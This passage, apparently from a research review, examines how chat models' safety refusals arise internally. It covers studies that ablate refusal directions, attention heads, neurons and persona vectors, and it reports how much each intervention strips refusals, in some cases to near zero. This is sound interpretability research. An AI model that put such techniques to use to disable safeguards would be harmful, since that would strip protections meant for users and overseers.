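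Removing each direction distinguished the two much better than adding it did. With the crime direction removed, Gemma refused nothing. Removing the humanizing direction stopped it from refusing the harmless prompts, but it still refused 45 of the harmful ones, down from 50. A study that only added vectors would have concluded that the two directions have the same function.

Joad and colleagues trace the common effect to shared sparse-autoencoder features. In each of three Gemma layers, between 421 and 591 of 16,384 features ranked among the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal. This overlap would appear if several sources fed one shared gate. It would also appear if the shared features only produced refusing language, since an added vector can activate such features directly.

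Removal had only a weak effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the crime direction, the model still refused 42 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues suggest that redundant paths remained. A less accurate estimate of the direction could also explain this weak effect, since they used sets of 32 prompts, while Arditi and colleagues used 128.

### When a refusal becomes a deflection

A model that stops refusing doesn't necessarily comply. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) ablated two groups of 250 sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, one associated with harmful requests and the other with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" A second language model classified the answers as formal refusals, deflections (which avoid the question without declining it) or other answers. The table gives the counts out of 20.

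| Requests and ablation | Refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no ablation | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, ablation at layer 20 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful, ablation at layer 31 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| About the model, no ablation at layer 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| About the model, ablation at layer 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

For questions about the model, most of the lost refusals became deflections, and only two of the 20 answers were neither refusals nor deflections. A classifier that looked for refusal phrases counted a drop in refusals of these questions from 100 to 35 percent under the same intervention. A reader who saw only that figure would wrongly think the safeguard had mostly gone.

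Each condition had 20 prompts, so one answer changes a rate by five percentage points, and deflections rose by three answers, from 7 to 10. On a separate compliance scale from 0 to 5, scores for questions about the model shifted by 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55), so there may have been no change. Scores for harmful requests at layer 20 shifted more clearly, by 0.85 (interval 0.30 to 1.50). Ablating random features left refusals at their normal level.

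Khindkar and Povarova also changed the model's wording without changing its decision. They added the direction for harmful requests while the model answered questions about itself. It still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but its use of words from a list of safety terms rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random vectors of equal size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The list includes phrases like "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. Even so, some of what is called a refusal direction seems to control the wording of refusals.

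*Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a similar split between how a model words a refusal and whether it objects. Ablating 50 neurons removed the standard refusal wording, but the model still warned that the request was harmful, even after 500 neurons were ablated. Those 50 neurons look like the origin of refusal if we measure refusal by the standard wording, but like a late component that controls the wording if we measure it by whether the model objects.

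### Safety heads

Zhou and colleagues looked for the causes of refusal in single attention heads. They first picked a different head for each request. To test whether the same heads matter across requests, they then ablated each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat in turn. Most ablations made no noticeable difference, but one head in layer 2 mattered far more than the rest. Disabling a group of three heads brought the share of harmful requests answered to about 72 percent. Disabling more than three lowered the share, because the model began to produce nonsense, which they counted as a failed attack.

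Blurring the attention of one to five heads raised the share of harmful requests answered by 58 to 72 percentage points. Shrinking the same heads' outputs nearly to zero changed it by at most 3 points. This would be surprising if the decision to refuse originated in these heads, because removing their output should stop refusals at least as well as scrambling it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model made up for the deleted output. But a blurred head still writes to the residual stream. It writes an average over the whole prompt so far, which later layers never normally receive, and this could disrupt a decision that doesn't depend on the head's own information. The two methods also picked largely different heads, which confounds the comparison. A better test would be to shrink the output of the layer 2 head itself and compare the result with blurring it.

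Zhou and colleagues also replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, the version from before chat and safety training. The combined model stayed almost as safe as the original, so safety training evidently didn't need to build special attention heads. The heads seem to supply information that the base model already extracted, and other parts turn it into a refusal. That fits their description of the heads as feature extractors. The heads could also be supplying something general that many tasks need, although ablating them only slightly lowered the model's scores on ordinary reasoning tests.

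When *ASGuard* (2025) repeated the search, the important heads were spread over early and late layers. No single place in the model stood out.

### The "refusal gate" in 0.1 percent of neurons

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* reports some of the largest drops in refusals, using one of the smallest interventions. The method finds the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons whose average activation differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, and sets their activations to zero. On 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 90 to 34 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 87 to 2 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper concludes that safety training builds a "refusal gate".

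The selection rule picks neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so it excludes any gate that stays open for every request. The selected neurons could be a source, a trigger, an amplifier or a relay. The study included no rescue test and no check for the harm signal elsewhere while the neurons were off, so its results don't distinguish between these roles.

Its best argument for a gate is a comparison with base models. Base models also contain late neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but zeroing or doubling them changed only the content of the text and never produced refusals. The paper infers that training gave an existing structure a new function. However, the individual neurons are mostly different. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B share only 17 of their top 200 refusal neurons. The base models also refused only 2 to 35 percent of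 the prompts before any intervention, which left little refusal to remove. Training that built a new harm detector would have produced the same contrast between base and chat models.

The neurons' location also doesn't show whether the safety decision originates in them or is gated there. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87 percent of the top refusal neurons lie in the last three layers, but the same method also places 86.5 percent of the neurons for naming capital cities and 82.5 percent of those for matching verbs to their subjects in those layers. The concentration is a general feature of how these models, or this method, represent differences between prompts, so it isn't evidence of a safety checkpoint just before the output.

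The paper's measurements are also inconsistent. In a second set of results for the same eight models, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate falls from 88.9 to 5.1 percent instead of from 90 to 34. The unmodified Llama-3.2-1B refuses 43.4 percent of harmful prompts in one table and 90 percent in the other. The paper attributes the different starting rates to the prompts used for choosing the neurons, but those prompts can't affect a model with no neurons switched off. Something else must have differed, such as the test prompts or the scoring, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

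Many of the lost refusals don't seem to have become harmful answers. The study also scored answers with StrongREJECT, a rubric that another model uses to rate how far an answer complies. After ablation, these scores rose by an average of 31 percent for the Qwen models but only 6 percent for the Llama models, although refusals in the Llama models fell by 37 to 68 percentage points.

The design therefore supports a more modest claim, that refusal in these chat models depends heavily on a small set of neurons in late layers that respond to harmful prompts.

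### How well scores pick out the neurons that matter

No one can ablate every combination of neurons, so researchers score individual neurons and ablate the highest-ranked ones. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (*Faithfulness to Refusal*, 2026) tested whether such rankings find parts that affect the output. They compared attribution scores, which trace an output back through the network to estimate each part's contribution, with simpler scores based on the size of weights or activations. They zeroed rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output.

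One test removed the 30 percent of rows that each score ranked as least important in Llama-3.1-8B. If a ranking is good, removing those rows should cause only a small rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation, both attribution methods, but about 140,000 when rows were ranked by average activation. The activation ranking was almost identical whether it used 8 text samples or 128, so a ranking can be repeatable and still misjudge which rows matter.

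In a harder test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that favor compliance with harmful requests and zeroed them to see whether refusals would rise. After they zeroed rows chosen by attribution scores, Llama-3.1-8B refused 82 to 95 percent of requests involving hate or crime and at most 8 percent of matched harmless requests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer.

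| Type of request | Refused after zeroing the selected rows | Refused after zeroing random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The score had identified more than the right layers. But the two attribution methods shared only 3 to 6 percent of their top rows, and intervening on either method's rows increased refusals. Many different sets of rows can therefore produce the same change. Eswar and colleagues say that they tested whether a set is sufficient and specific, and that their results don't show it to be necessary. A high attribution score marks a good place to intervene, but calling the top-scoring rows *the* refusal mechanism requires further evidence.

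The new refusals were also less selective than they appeared on the matched prompts. On a harder set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. The edits for hate and crime lowered accuracy on school-level math problems by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the method had to remove so many rows that the models' general abilities collapsed.

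### Controls for ablation

The random rows in that experiment show why a control of equal size is essential. Llama-3.1-8B refused 49 percent of the hate requests before any edit and 27 percent after the random edit, so damage in arbitrary places removed almost half of the refusals. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows with the highest average activation, the rate fell to 12 percent, which they attribute to the loss of general infrastructure that refusal depends on. A large drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that an ablation has hit anything specific to refusal. This objection also applies to the contrastive neuron study, which reports no test with random neurons, though it removed a much smaller share of the model.

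A random control should match the real intervention in everything except the choice of parts. Random neurons should be equal in number to the real ones and in the same layers, a random added vector should have the same length as the real one, and every control should go through the same processing. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) translated refusal directions from one model architecture into another and removed them there. This weakened refusal as much as removing the second model's own direction did. Random directions translated the same way had no such effect in any of six pairings, so the translation step can't explain the result. Researchers who choose the best of many candidates should compare it with the best of equally many random ones, since the best of a large random sample can look strong by chance.

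Coherence needs a separate check because damaged output can distort the refusal count in either direction. The contrastive neuron study also tested a steering method that degrades text at high strength. At one setting in Qwen2.5-72B, the text was badly repetitive and the study's keyword classifier labeled 98 percent of the answers as refusals. A different keyword list could have led it to count the same text as compliance. The study's quality score measures only repeated phrases and would miss fluent nonsense, so the study also included a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy on that test stayed within one point of normal.

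Arditi and colleagues likewise found little change on most general tests after removing the refusal direction. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where Gemma 7B fell from 47.1 to 44.7 percent. They note that its topics, such as conspiracy theories and stereotypes, are close to what models refuse to discuss. The drop may therefore come from the loss of refusal rather than from general damage to the model.

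A single score can misclassify an answer even when the text is coherent. Arditi and colleagues used two scores, one from a search for stock phrases and one from a separate model that detects harmful content. The next table shows how such scores would typically classify different answers to a harmful request.

| Answer | Phrase search | Harmful-content detector |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | Refusal | Safe |
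| Warning or change of subject, with no help | Often not a refusal | Safe |
| Harmful instructions | Not a refusal | Unsafe |
| Harmful instructions after an apology | Refusal | Unsafe |
| Gibberish | Depends on the phrases | Usually safe |

The phrase search does not distinguish deflection from compliance, and the detector does not distinguish refusal from deflection or gibberish. Zhou and colleagues' phrase list also contains "However" and "In fact", which can appear in a compliant answer. A study of where refusal comes from should report refusal, deflection, compliance and gibberish separately, for both harmful and harmless prompts. If refusals turn into deflections, the model may well still be responding to the harm, and if they turn into gibberish, the experiment provides little evidence about refusal.

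A null result also needs a control, because a single search can miss backup neurons. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) therefore repeats its search after silencing the neurons it has already confirmed, and uses a new control in each round.

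## Swapping activations between harmful and harmless requests

The studies of heads and neurons described so far mostly removed components. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank also swapped components' activations between prompts to look for the ones that turn recognized content into a refusal. Most of the work was on Qwen3-8B, where the "harmful" prompts were political questions that Chinese models tend to censor.

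### Political censorship as a test case

A Chinese model may refuse to discuss what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 but answer the same question about the Berlin Wall. Censorship is easier to study than most safety behavior because researchers know the sensitive topics in advance, can write closely matched controls, and can check the answers against the historical record.

Models also differ widely in how they respond, even when probes detect political sensitivity in them about equally well. The table gives the full breakdown for the four models in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, based on human reviews of 32 Chinese-language answers from each. An answer can belong to more than one category.

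| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Two raters agreed on every refusal but much less often on what counts as evasion, so the evasion column is the least certain.

GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese. The model clearly had the knowledge, so something about the Chinese prompt kept it from answering.

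Refusals are a poor measure of this kind of control. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none, but an automated judge gave the newer models' answers the highest possible score for pro-government slant. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that deflections made up 23 percent of models' political answers in Chinese and only 2 percent in English. Some of the content missing from DeepSeek-R1's answers is visible in its written reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two on 99 heavily censored topics, and in nearly every case the reasoning contained more of the topic's keywords.

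Frank also tried to remove the censorship by subtracting the direction that separates sensitive questions from controls. He concludes that three of four models then answered accurately, but among 32 answers pooled across models, the number of accurate ones rose only from 15 to 17 and the number of evasive ones fell only from 6 to 4.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but made things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and 39 percent of its answers were about the wrong event. Frank infers that this model stores its knowledge of an event along the same direction as the event's sensitivity. However, the intervention subtracted the direction 2 to 20 times over, which reverses the signal instead of erasing it. This overshoot could account for some of the invented history, but it can't be the whole explanation, because subtracting a safety direction in the same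 way produced no wrong events.

Political censorship may also be an imperfect stand-in for safety. In Qwen3-8B, the direction for political sensitivity is almost perpendicular to the one for harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.06. A component that matters for questions about Tiananmen may therefore have no effect on requests about weapons.

### Four steps on Qwen3-8B

*How Alignment Routes* uses 120 pairs of political questions, eight on each of 15 topics. One pair asks whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether Vladimir Putin is one. According to automated judges, Qwen3-8B refused all eight questions about Tiananmen, one about Falun Gong and none of the other 104. Human raters would probably have counted more, since two raters found 22 and 44 refusals in one set of 120 answers where an automatic check found 9. Even so, most of these prompts produce slanted, evasive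 or factual answers rather than refusals, so the components Frank found in this model may not be specific to refusal.

Frank began by ranking all 1,152 attention heads by direct logit attribution. The candidate trigger described earlier, L17.H17 (head 17 in layer 17), ranked 292nd and supplied less than 1 percent of the total, so a search that relied on this ranking would have missed it. Changing the refusal and answer tokens moved it only between 277th and 314th place.

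Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found the same blind spot when studying Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model with a different architecture. Direct logit attribution assigned the model's attention layers almost no role in refusal. Using a gradient method that also estimates effects through later layers, the researchers then found an attention layer that pushed against refusal as hard as the strongest component pushed toward it.

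The second step was a directional intervention on individual heads. For a head's activation z and a direction q of length 1, Frank replaced z with

z′ = z − 5(z·q)q

Multiplying by 5 changes the part of z along q to −4 times its original value, which pushes the head in the opposite direction. Multiplying by 1 would give ordinary directional ablation. Frank then gave the model the sensitive question and measured the probability it assigned to the answer to the control question. If the intervention raises that probability, the head normally helps make the two responses differ.

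Nats measure loss on a logarithmic scale, so a reduction of 0.1 nats per token makes each token about 10 percent more likely on average. The largest effect, 0.137 nats per token, came from L22.H7, a head five layers after L17.H17. Frank ranked the heads on an initial set of prompts and took the top ten to the third step.

That step was activation interchange. Let s be the sensitive prompt, c its control, and ℓ(p) the loss on the answer to c when the model reads prompt p. Then, with each quantity averaged over the pairs,

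gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activation from c)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activation from s) − ℓ(c)] / gap

Necessity is the share of the gap that closes when one head's activation on a sensitive question is replaced with its activation on a harmless one. Sufficiency is the share that opens under the reverse swap. Head L17.H17 had the best combination of the two, with a necessity of 1.13 percent and a sufficiency of 0.34 percent.

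Frank's published statistics imply a gap of about 4.9 nats per token. Swapping in the control activation therefore lowers the loss by about 0.055 nats, which makes each token of the control answer roughly 6 percent more likely. For example, a probability of 1 percent would rise to 1.06 percent. Swapping in the other direction lowers each token's probability by less than 2 percent.

These effects are small but unlikely to be noise. Frank randomly flipped the signs of the results for each pair 10,000 times, and no random version produced a combined score as high as the real one, even when the comparison used the best of the ten heads in each random version.

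In the last step, Frank set L17.H17 to zero, which weakened the direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested. The biggest drop was in L22.H7, the head with the largest directional effect. The sixth head, L22.H6, strengthened, offsetting almost a third of the combined loss.

Disabling any head disturbs later ones somewhat, so Frank repeated the knockout on 20 pairs with ten random heads from similar depths. Knocking out L17.H17 reduced the later contributions by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for the random heads and 7.7 percent for the most disruptive of them. The difference supports a real link between L17.H17 and the later heads, but knocking out a random head caused more than a third as much suppression on average.

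### What a one percent effect can support

The percentages are hard to interpret because the gap includes much more than censorship. "The Berlin Wall fell" is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square even from a model with no political training, because it answers a different question. Much of the 4.9-nat gap must come from this change of subject.

L17.H17 could therefore account for much more than 1.13 percent of the part that involves censorship, or for none of it. A head that only carried the name of the place would pass both tests, because it would make the control answer more likely in one swap and less likely in the other. To check this, one could swap the head between two questions that the model answers freely, such as one about the Berlin Wall and one about another historical event. If L17.H17 responds specifically to sensitivity, its effect should mostly disappear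 in that swap. Frank found that the candidate heads' measured effects fell sharply in all three main models when sensitive requests were given in an altered form, which is consistent with a component that depends on recognizing the content.

"Strongest" also means only the strongest of the ten heads on which Frank ran interchange, which left 1,142 untested. A better trigger could have missed the list if the directional intervention happened to affect it little. When Frank screened all the heads with another measure, L31.H3, which wasn't among the ten, came first and L17.H17 came 57th. The statistical test accounts for choosing the best of ten heads, but it doesn't cover the heads that weren't tested.

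The search also didn't cover the MLP layers in the same way. Frank later compared them with L17.H17 by their effect on an internal direction for political sensitivity. Under interchange, the head scored about 2 and the top MLP layers scored 5.2 to 8.7. The larger effect isn't surprising, since an entire MLP layer is much bigger than one head, but it means that substantial routes around the head probably exist. Nobody has worked out which parts of those layers matter.

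Even a large effect in both directions wouldn't prove that L17.H17 is the source, since a trigger that carries the signal would show the same effect. Political sensitivity is already readable in layers 15 and 16, before the head acts, which is a better reason to call the head a trigger. Disabling a head in layer 17 can't erase anything from those earlier layers. The experiments don't show how much of the earlier signal the head uses.

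Swapping many heads together produces much larger effects. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) wrote pairs of requests that differ by one word, such as "bomb" and "model". They selected "detection heads", whose attention shifts to the harmful word, and "refusal heads", which write along a refusal direction while the model answers. They swapped only the detection heads' outputs and measured how strongly the refusal heads responded.

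In five of the six models, putting the harmless outputs into the harmful run closed 19.5 to 34.6 percent of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and putting the harmful outputs into the harmless run closed 39.4 to 70.6 percent. In Llama-3-8B, the swaps closed 0.7 and 18.2 percent, respectively.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Frank's. Chu and colleagues swapped a group of heads instead of one, and they measured a contribution inside the model instead of the probability of a whole answer. Their paired requests also differ by only one word, which leaves fewer unrelated differences between them, although "bomb" and "model" still differ in meaning as well as harmfulness.

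In all six models, inserting the harmful signal had more effect than removing it. An OR circuit behaves this way, so the detection heads may be one of several routes from harmful words to refusal. Chu and colleagues point out that a shared earlier cause can't explain the link between these heads and refusal, because swapping keeps everything before the heads fixed. But the heads may still be passing on what earlier components computed.

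### Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B

Frank repeated the four steps on two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the candidate triggers had larger effects. In the table, a later head counts as weaker or stronger after the knockout only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excludes zero.

| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate trigger | L17.H17 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
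| Necessity | 1.1% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Later heads tested | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Weaker after knockout | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Stronger after knockout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both smaller models, unlike in Qwen3-8B, the head with the best interchange score also had the largest directional effect. Each of these models has hundreds of heads, so agreement between the two methods on one head is better evidence than either result alone.

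The head that became stronger in Phi-4-mini was L16.H13, which Frank describes as the top amplifier. This is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism, because if L16.H13 mainly strengthened a signal from L13.H7, disabling L13.H7 should have weakened L16.H13. L16.H13 may get its signal from somewhere else, or it may increase its output to offset the loss, a form of self-repair.

The Gemma test also gives a rough estimate of the knockout measure's error. Frank included two heads from layers before the candidate trigger. A later head can't affect an earlier one at the same token, but the measured contributions of these two heads still changed by up to 0.001, probably because the measure rescales every contribution by the size of the final activation, which the knockout alters. The two weakened later heads in Gemma changed by 0.005 and 0.010, well beyond this error. In Qwen3-8B, the two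 smallest drops were only 0.002 and 0.004, with confidence intervals that end just short of zero, so the count of five out of six overstates the evidence for those two.

Frank also screened nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but didn't run a knockout or check the models' answers. The best interchange candidates had necessity scores of 1.0 to 4.7 percent. In seven of the nine models, the head with the best interchange score wasn't the one with the largest directional effect. For Llama-3.3-70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to heads 51 layers apart, and the head with the higher necessity had a slightly negative sufficiency. These screens show that single heads with small measurable effects are easy to find in many models, but not that the heads do the same job.

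### From internal effects to answers

None of these measurements is a count of refusals. To test whether the heads affect what a model writes, Frank disabled different groups of heads in Phi-4-mini and had human raters judge the answers without knowing which group was disabled. The raters scored 33 answers per condition.

| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
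| L13.H7 alone | 32 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An earlier, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Disabling the candidate trigger made almost no difference, although it had the highest scores of any head tested in that model. The 33 answers are too few to rule out an effect on up to about one request in six, but they do rule out an effect as large as the one Zhou and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7b-chat, where disabling a single head per request stopped most refusals.

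Raters scored answers to 15 requests both with and without ten heads disabled. Disabling the heads changed 11 answers from refusal to something else and none the other way. The number of heads can't be the only explanation, since disabling the group of 26 had less effect. But none of the conditions disabled ten random heads, so general damage to the model could still explain the effect. The raters only marked whether an answer was a refusal, so their ratings don't show how many of the other 25 answers were harmful, evasive or incoherent.

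These results fit a decision spread over several heads, including L13.H7. If all refusals passed through a single component, blocking it would have stopped them.

In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between internal and visible effects is wider. The model had the highest necessity score of the three, but disabling a whole band of candidate heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30. An automatic check scored those answers and may have missed some changes, but it is unlikely to have missed a general collapse of refusal.

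Frank also tested whether an internal signal, measured along a sensitivity direction, could predict which requests Phi-4-mini would refuse. Across 96 answers from all the interventions, refusals were more common when the signal stayed high, with a correlation of 0.43. But this correlation came from differences between the interventions. Within each intervention it was −0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.22. The signal could therefore help distinguish a strong intervention from a weak one, but it did not predict which requests the model would refuse under a given intervention. Three of the five interventions produced nearly uniform answers, which left little variation to predict.

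Kompella and Mahajan found a similar contrast between single heads and larger parts in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. Halving the output of its last attention layer made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Removing the four heads that seemed most responsible produced no new refusals. The generation limit cut off many of the answers in the second test, so that result is the weaker of the two.

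An internal measure can also miss an effect on behavior. In Chu and colleagues' experiment on Llama-3-8B, swapping the detection heads' activations hardly changed the refusal heads. Yet doubling the detection heads' output raised the share of safe answers under an automated attack from 72 to 97 percent. The detection heads probably influence the answer through a route outside the chosen refusal heads.

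### How the claims narrowed

Frank has revised the paper several times, and the conclusions have become more modest. In an April 2026 version, Frank wrote of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, "we show where that direction originates". In the October version, Frank states that the study doesn't show where a general refusal direction originates. The experiments support the narrower statement, because they identify heads that affect later heads but don't trace the refusal direction back to whatever first sets it.

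In April, Frank described the same mechanism as confirmed in nine models from six labs. The later version separates the three models that went through all four steps from the nine that had only the screens, and no longer treats heads in different models as counterparts. It also drops the suggestion that triggers sit deeper in larger models because those models need more layers to recognize the content. The candidates were relatively deeper in the larger model of each pair compared, but Frank didn't test why.

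In April, Frank scored interchange by its effect on direct logit attribution, the measure that had ranked L17.H17 so low. The later version instead uses the likelihood of the control answer, which includes effects through later layers and doesn't depend on a choice of refusal words. Necessity percentages from the two versions therefore measure different things, even when they are similar.

The listing for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still carries an earlier abstract with stronger claims. In it, Frank calls the gate "causally necessary" and reports the same pattern in twelve models. But disabling that gate in Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals in place. Phi-4-mini is the only one of the three main models for which humans scored the answers after a knockout.

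## Adding a signal before or after a suspected gate

In a rescue test on the toy model, only a signal added after the closed gate restored the refusal. A real model has dozens of layers, so researchers can add the signal at several depths. If adding it before a certain layer fails to restore the refusal but adding it later succeeds, the gate is probably near that layer.

This reasoning needs two checks. The early addition has to cause refusals when nothing blocks it, because otherwise its failure to cause them is not evidence of a gate. The late addition should not make the model refuse harmless requests. If it does, the vector might simply be raising the scores of words like "sorry", since it is added close to the output.

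The block may also not be a gate at all. Suppose that a counterweight p subtracts from the refusal score instead of closing the path:

R = (d + s₁) − p + s₂ − 2

Here s₁ is a signal added before the counterweight, and s₂ is one added after it. The table compares a closed gate (c = 0) with a counterweight of p = 4, on a harmful request with d = 4.

| | Closed gate | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | R = −2, answers | R = −2, answers |
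| 4 added before | R = −2, answers | R = 2, refuses |
| 4 added after | R = 2, refuses | R = 2, refuses |

Adding the signal after the suspected gate can restore the behavior whether or not the component is a gate. Only the failure of the earlier addition is evidence for a gate, so the case for one depends on how reliable that negative result is.

### Content features that feed the refusal direction

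Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, build on work by Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), who looked for features upstream of the refusal direction. In Gemma-2-2B, Lee, Breck and Arditi measured how far the layer 15 activation at the end of the prompt extends along the refusal direction. They then computed the gradient g of this measure with respect to the activations at layer 5, which gives the direction in which a small change at layer 5 raises the measure fastest. They scored each sparse-autoencoder feature, with direction f, by summing f·g over the tokens of the prompt.

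The researchers tried this on three borderline requests that the model normally answers. One asked for a strategy for hugging a person. Its highest-scoring features included sexual content and domination, while features for social gestures and farewells had negative scores, meaning they pushed away from refusal. For a request about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, the search found a feature for infectious disease. When the researchers added that feature at layer 5, only while the model processed the prompt, the model refused and warned about a dangerous pathogen. Adding the refusal direction instead produced refusals with different content.

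These features therefore act before the refusal direction and can cause a refusal through it. But the researchers picked the three prompts by hand and expect the method to work mainly on borderline requests. The matching explanations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a feature for infectious disease could make a model mention pathogens in any kind of answer.

A gradient can miss a detector when the gate is closed. In the toy model R = c·d − 2, the slope with respect to the detector d is the gate c, which is zero when the gate is closed. The slope with respect to the gate is d, which is largest on clearly harmful requests, so a high score could belong to a detector or a gate. Lee, Breck and Arditi's measure also stops at layer 15, so it misses anything that blocks refusal in later layers.

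### Changing the judgment or changing the reply

An added vector might make a model refuse because it now represents the request as harmful, or because the vector pushes the reply toward words of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) presents a test designed to distinguish these causes in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

The activations came from the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that a chat template adds to end the user's turn. Without those markers, the models refused harmful requests much less often, so part of the refusal seems to form while the models process the markers.

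Zhao and colleagues then looked at requests the models had handled wrongly. Harmful requests that a model had accepted resembled other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but resembled accepted harmless requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that a model had refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect harmfulness, and the later one the model's decision.

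The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish them.

In their *reply inversion task*, the two directions should have opposite effects. The prompt states what a user wants, asks whether the request could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the model see more harm should therefore shift its reply toward "Certainly", while one that only makes refusal words more likely should shift it toward "No". The table gives the examples Zhao and colleagues use to summarize their results.

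| Request | Intervention | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness direction reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changes the reply as a changed judgment would. The direction can't just be pushing the model toward words of refusal, because it turns "No" into "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction produces "No" for both the cake and the bomb prompts, which is hard to explain as an increase in perceived danger.

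The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harmfulness is less direct. If the added vector pushes the model toward "No" regardless of the request, it could hide a change in that judgment. Asking the model to answer with neutral labels, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would remove most of this problem.

A reader of the paper's online summary pointed out that answering "No" to this question isn't really refusing, since the model does answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by drawing out words the model uses to refuse. This fits Khindkar and Povarova's finding that a similar direction changed the wording of refusals more than the decision.

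In terms of the toy model, the harmfulness direction acts like a signal added before the step that turns harm into refusal, and the refusal direction acts like one added after it. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. Several sources feeding one later step would produce this pattern.

The same distinction helps to explain what happens when someone fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further, to accept harmful requests. According to Zhao and colleagues, this has minimal impact on the model's internal judgment of harmfulness. The training must then have changed something that comes after that judgment, or the influence the judgment has on the reply. (One later method, *HARC* (2026), tries to train the two directions to move together.)

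It is less clear how long after the harmfulness judgment the training acted. The paper's abstract mentions only that judgment, but Zhao and colleagues write on their project page that the refusal signal also changed little. If so, the training acted later than the refusal direction. A rescue test in the fine-tuned model could narrow this down. If adding the harmfulness direction no longer caused refusals but adding the refusal direction did, the change would lie between them. If neither caused refusals, the change would lie after both.

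### A persona vector that stops refusal

Zhong and Li used additions at different depths to argue for a gate in the late layers. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28. Their main tool was a "compliant persona" vector, the average difference between activations under instructions to answer fully and under instructions to withhold information. They added it at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests, and combined this with one of two kinds of rescue. They either added the refusal direction at layer 14, at layer 22, or at both 22 and 24, or removed the persona direction at a single layer by directional ablation.

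The table shows how many replies contained a refusal phrase and how many Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged as unsafe.

| Intervention | Llama: refused | Llama: flagged | Qwen: refused | Qwen: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 4.8% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 41.9% | 31.9% | 33.5% |
| Same, refusal added at 14 | 2.6% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 78.3% |
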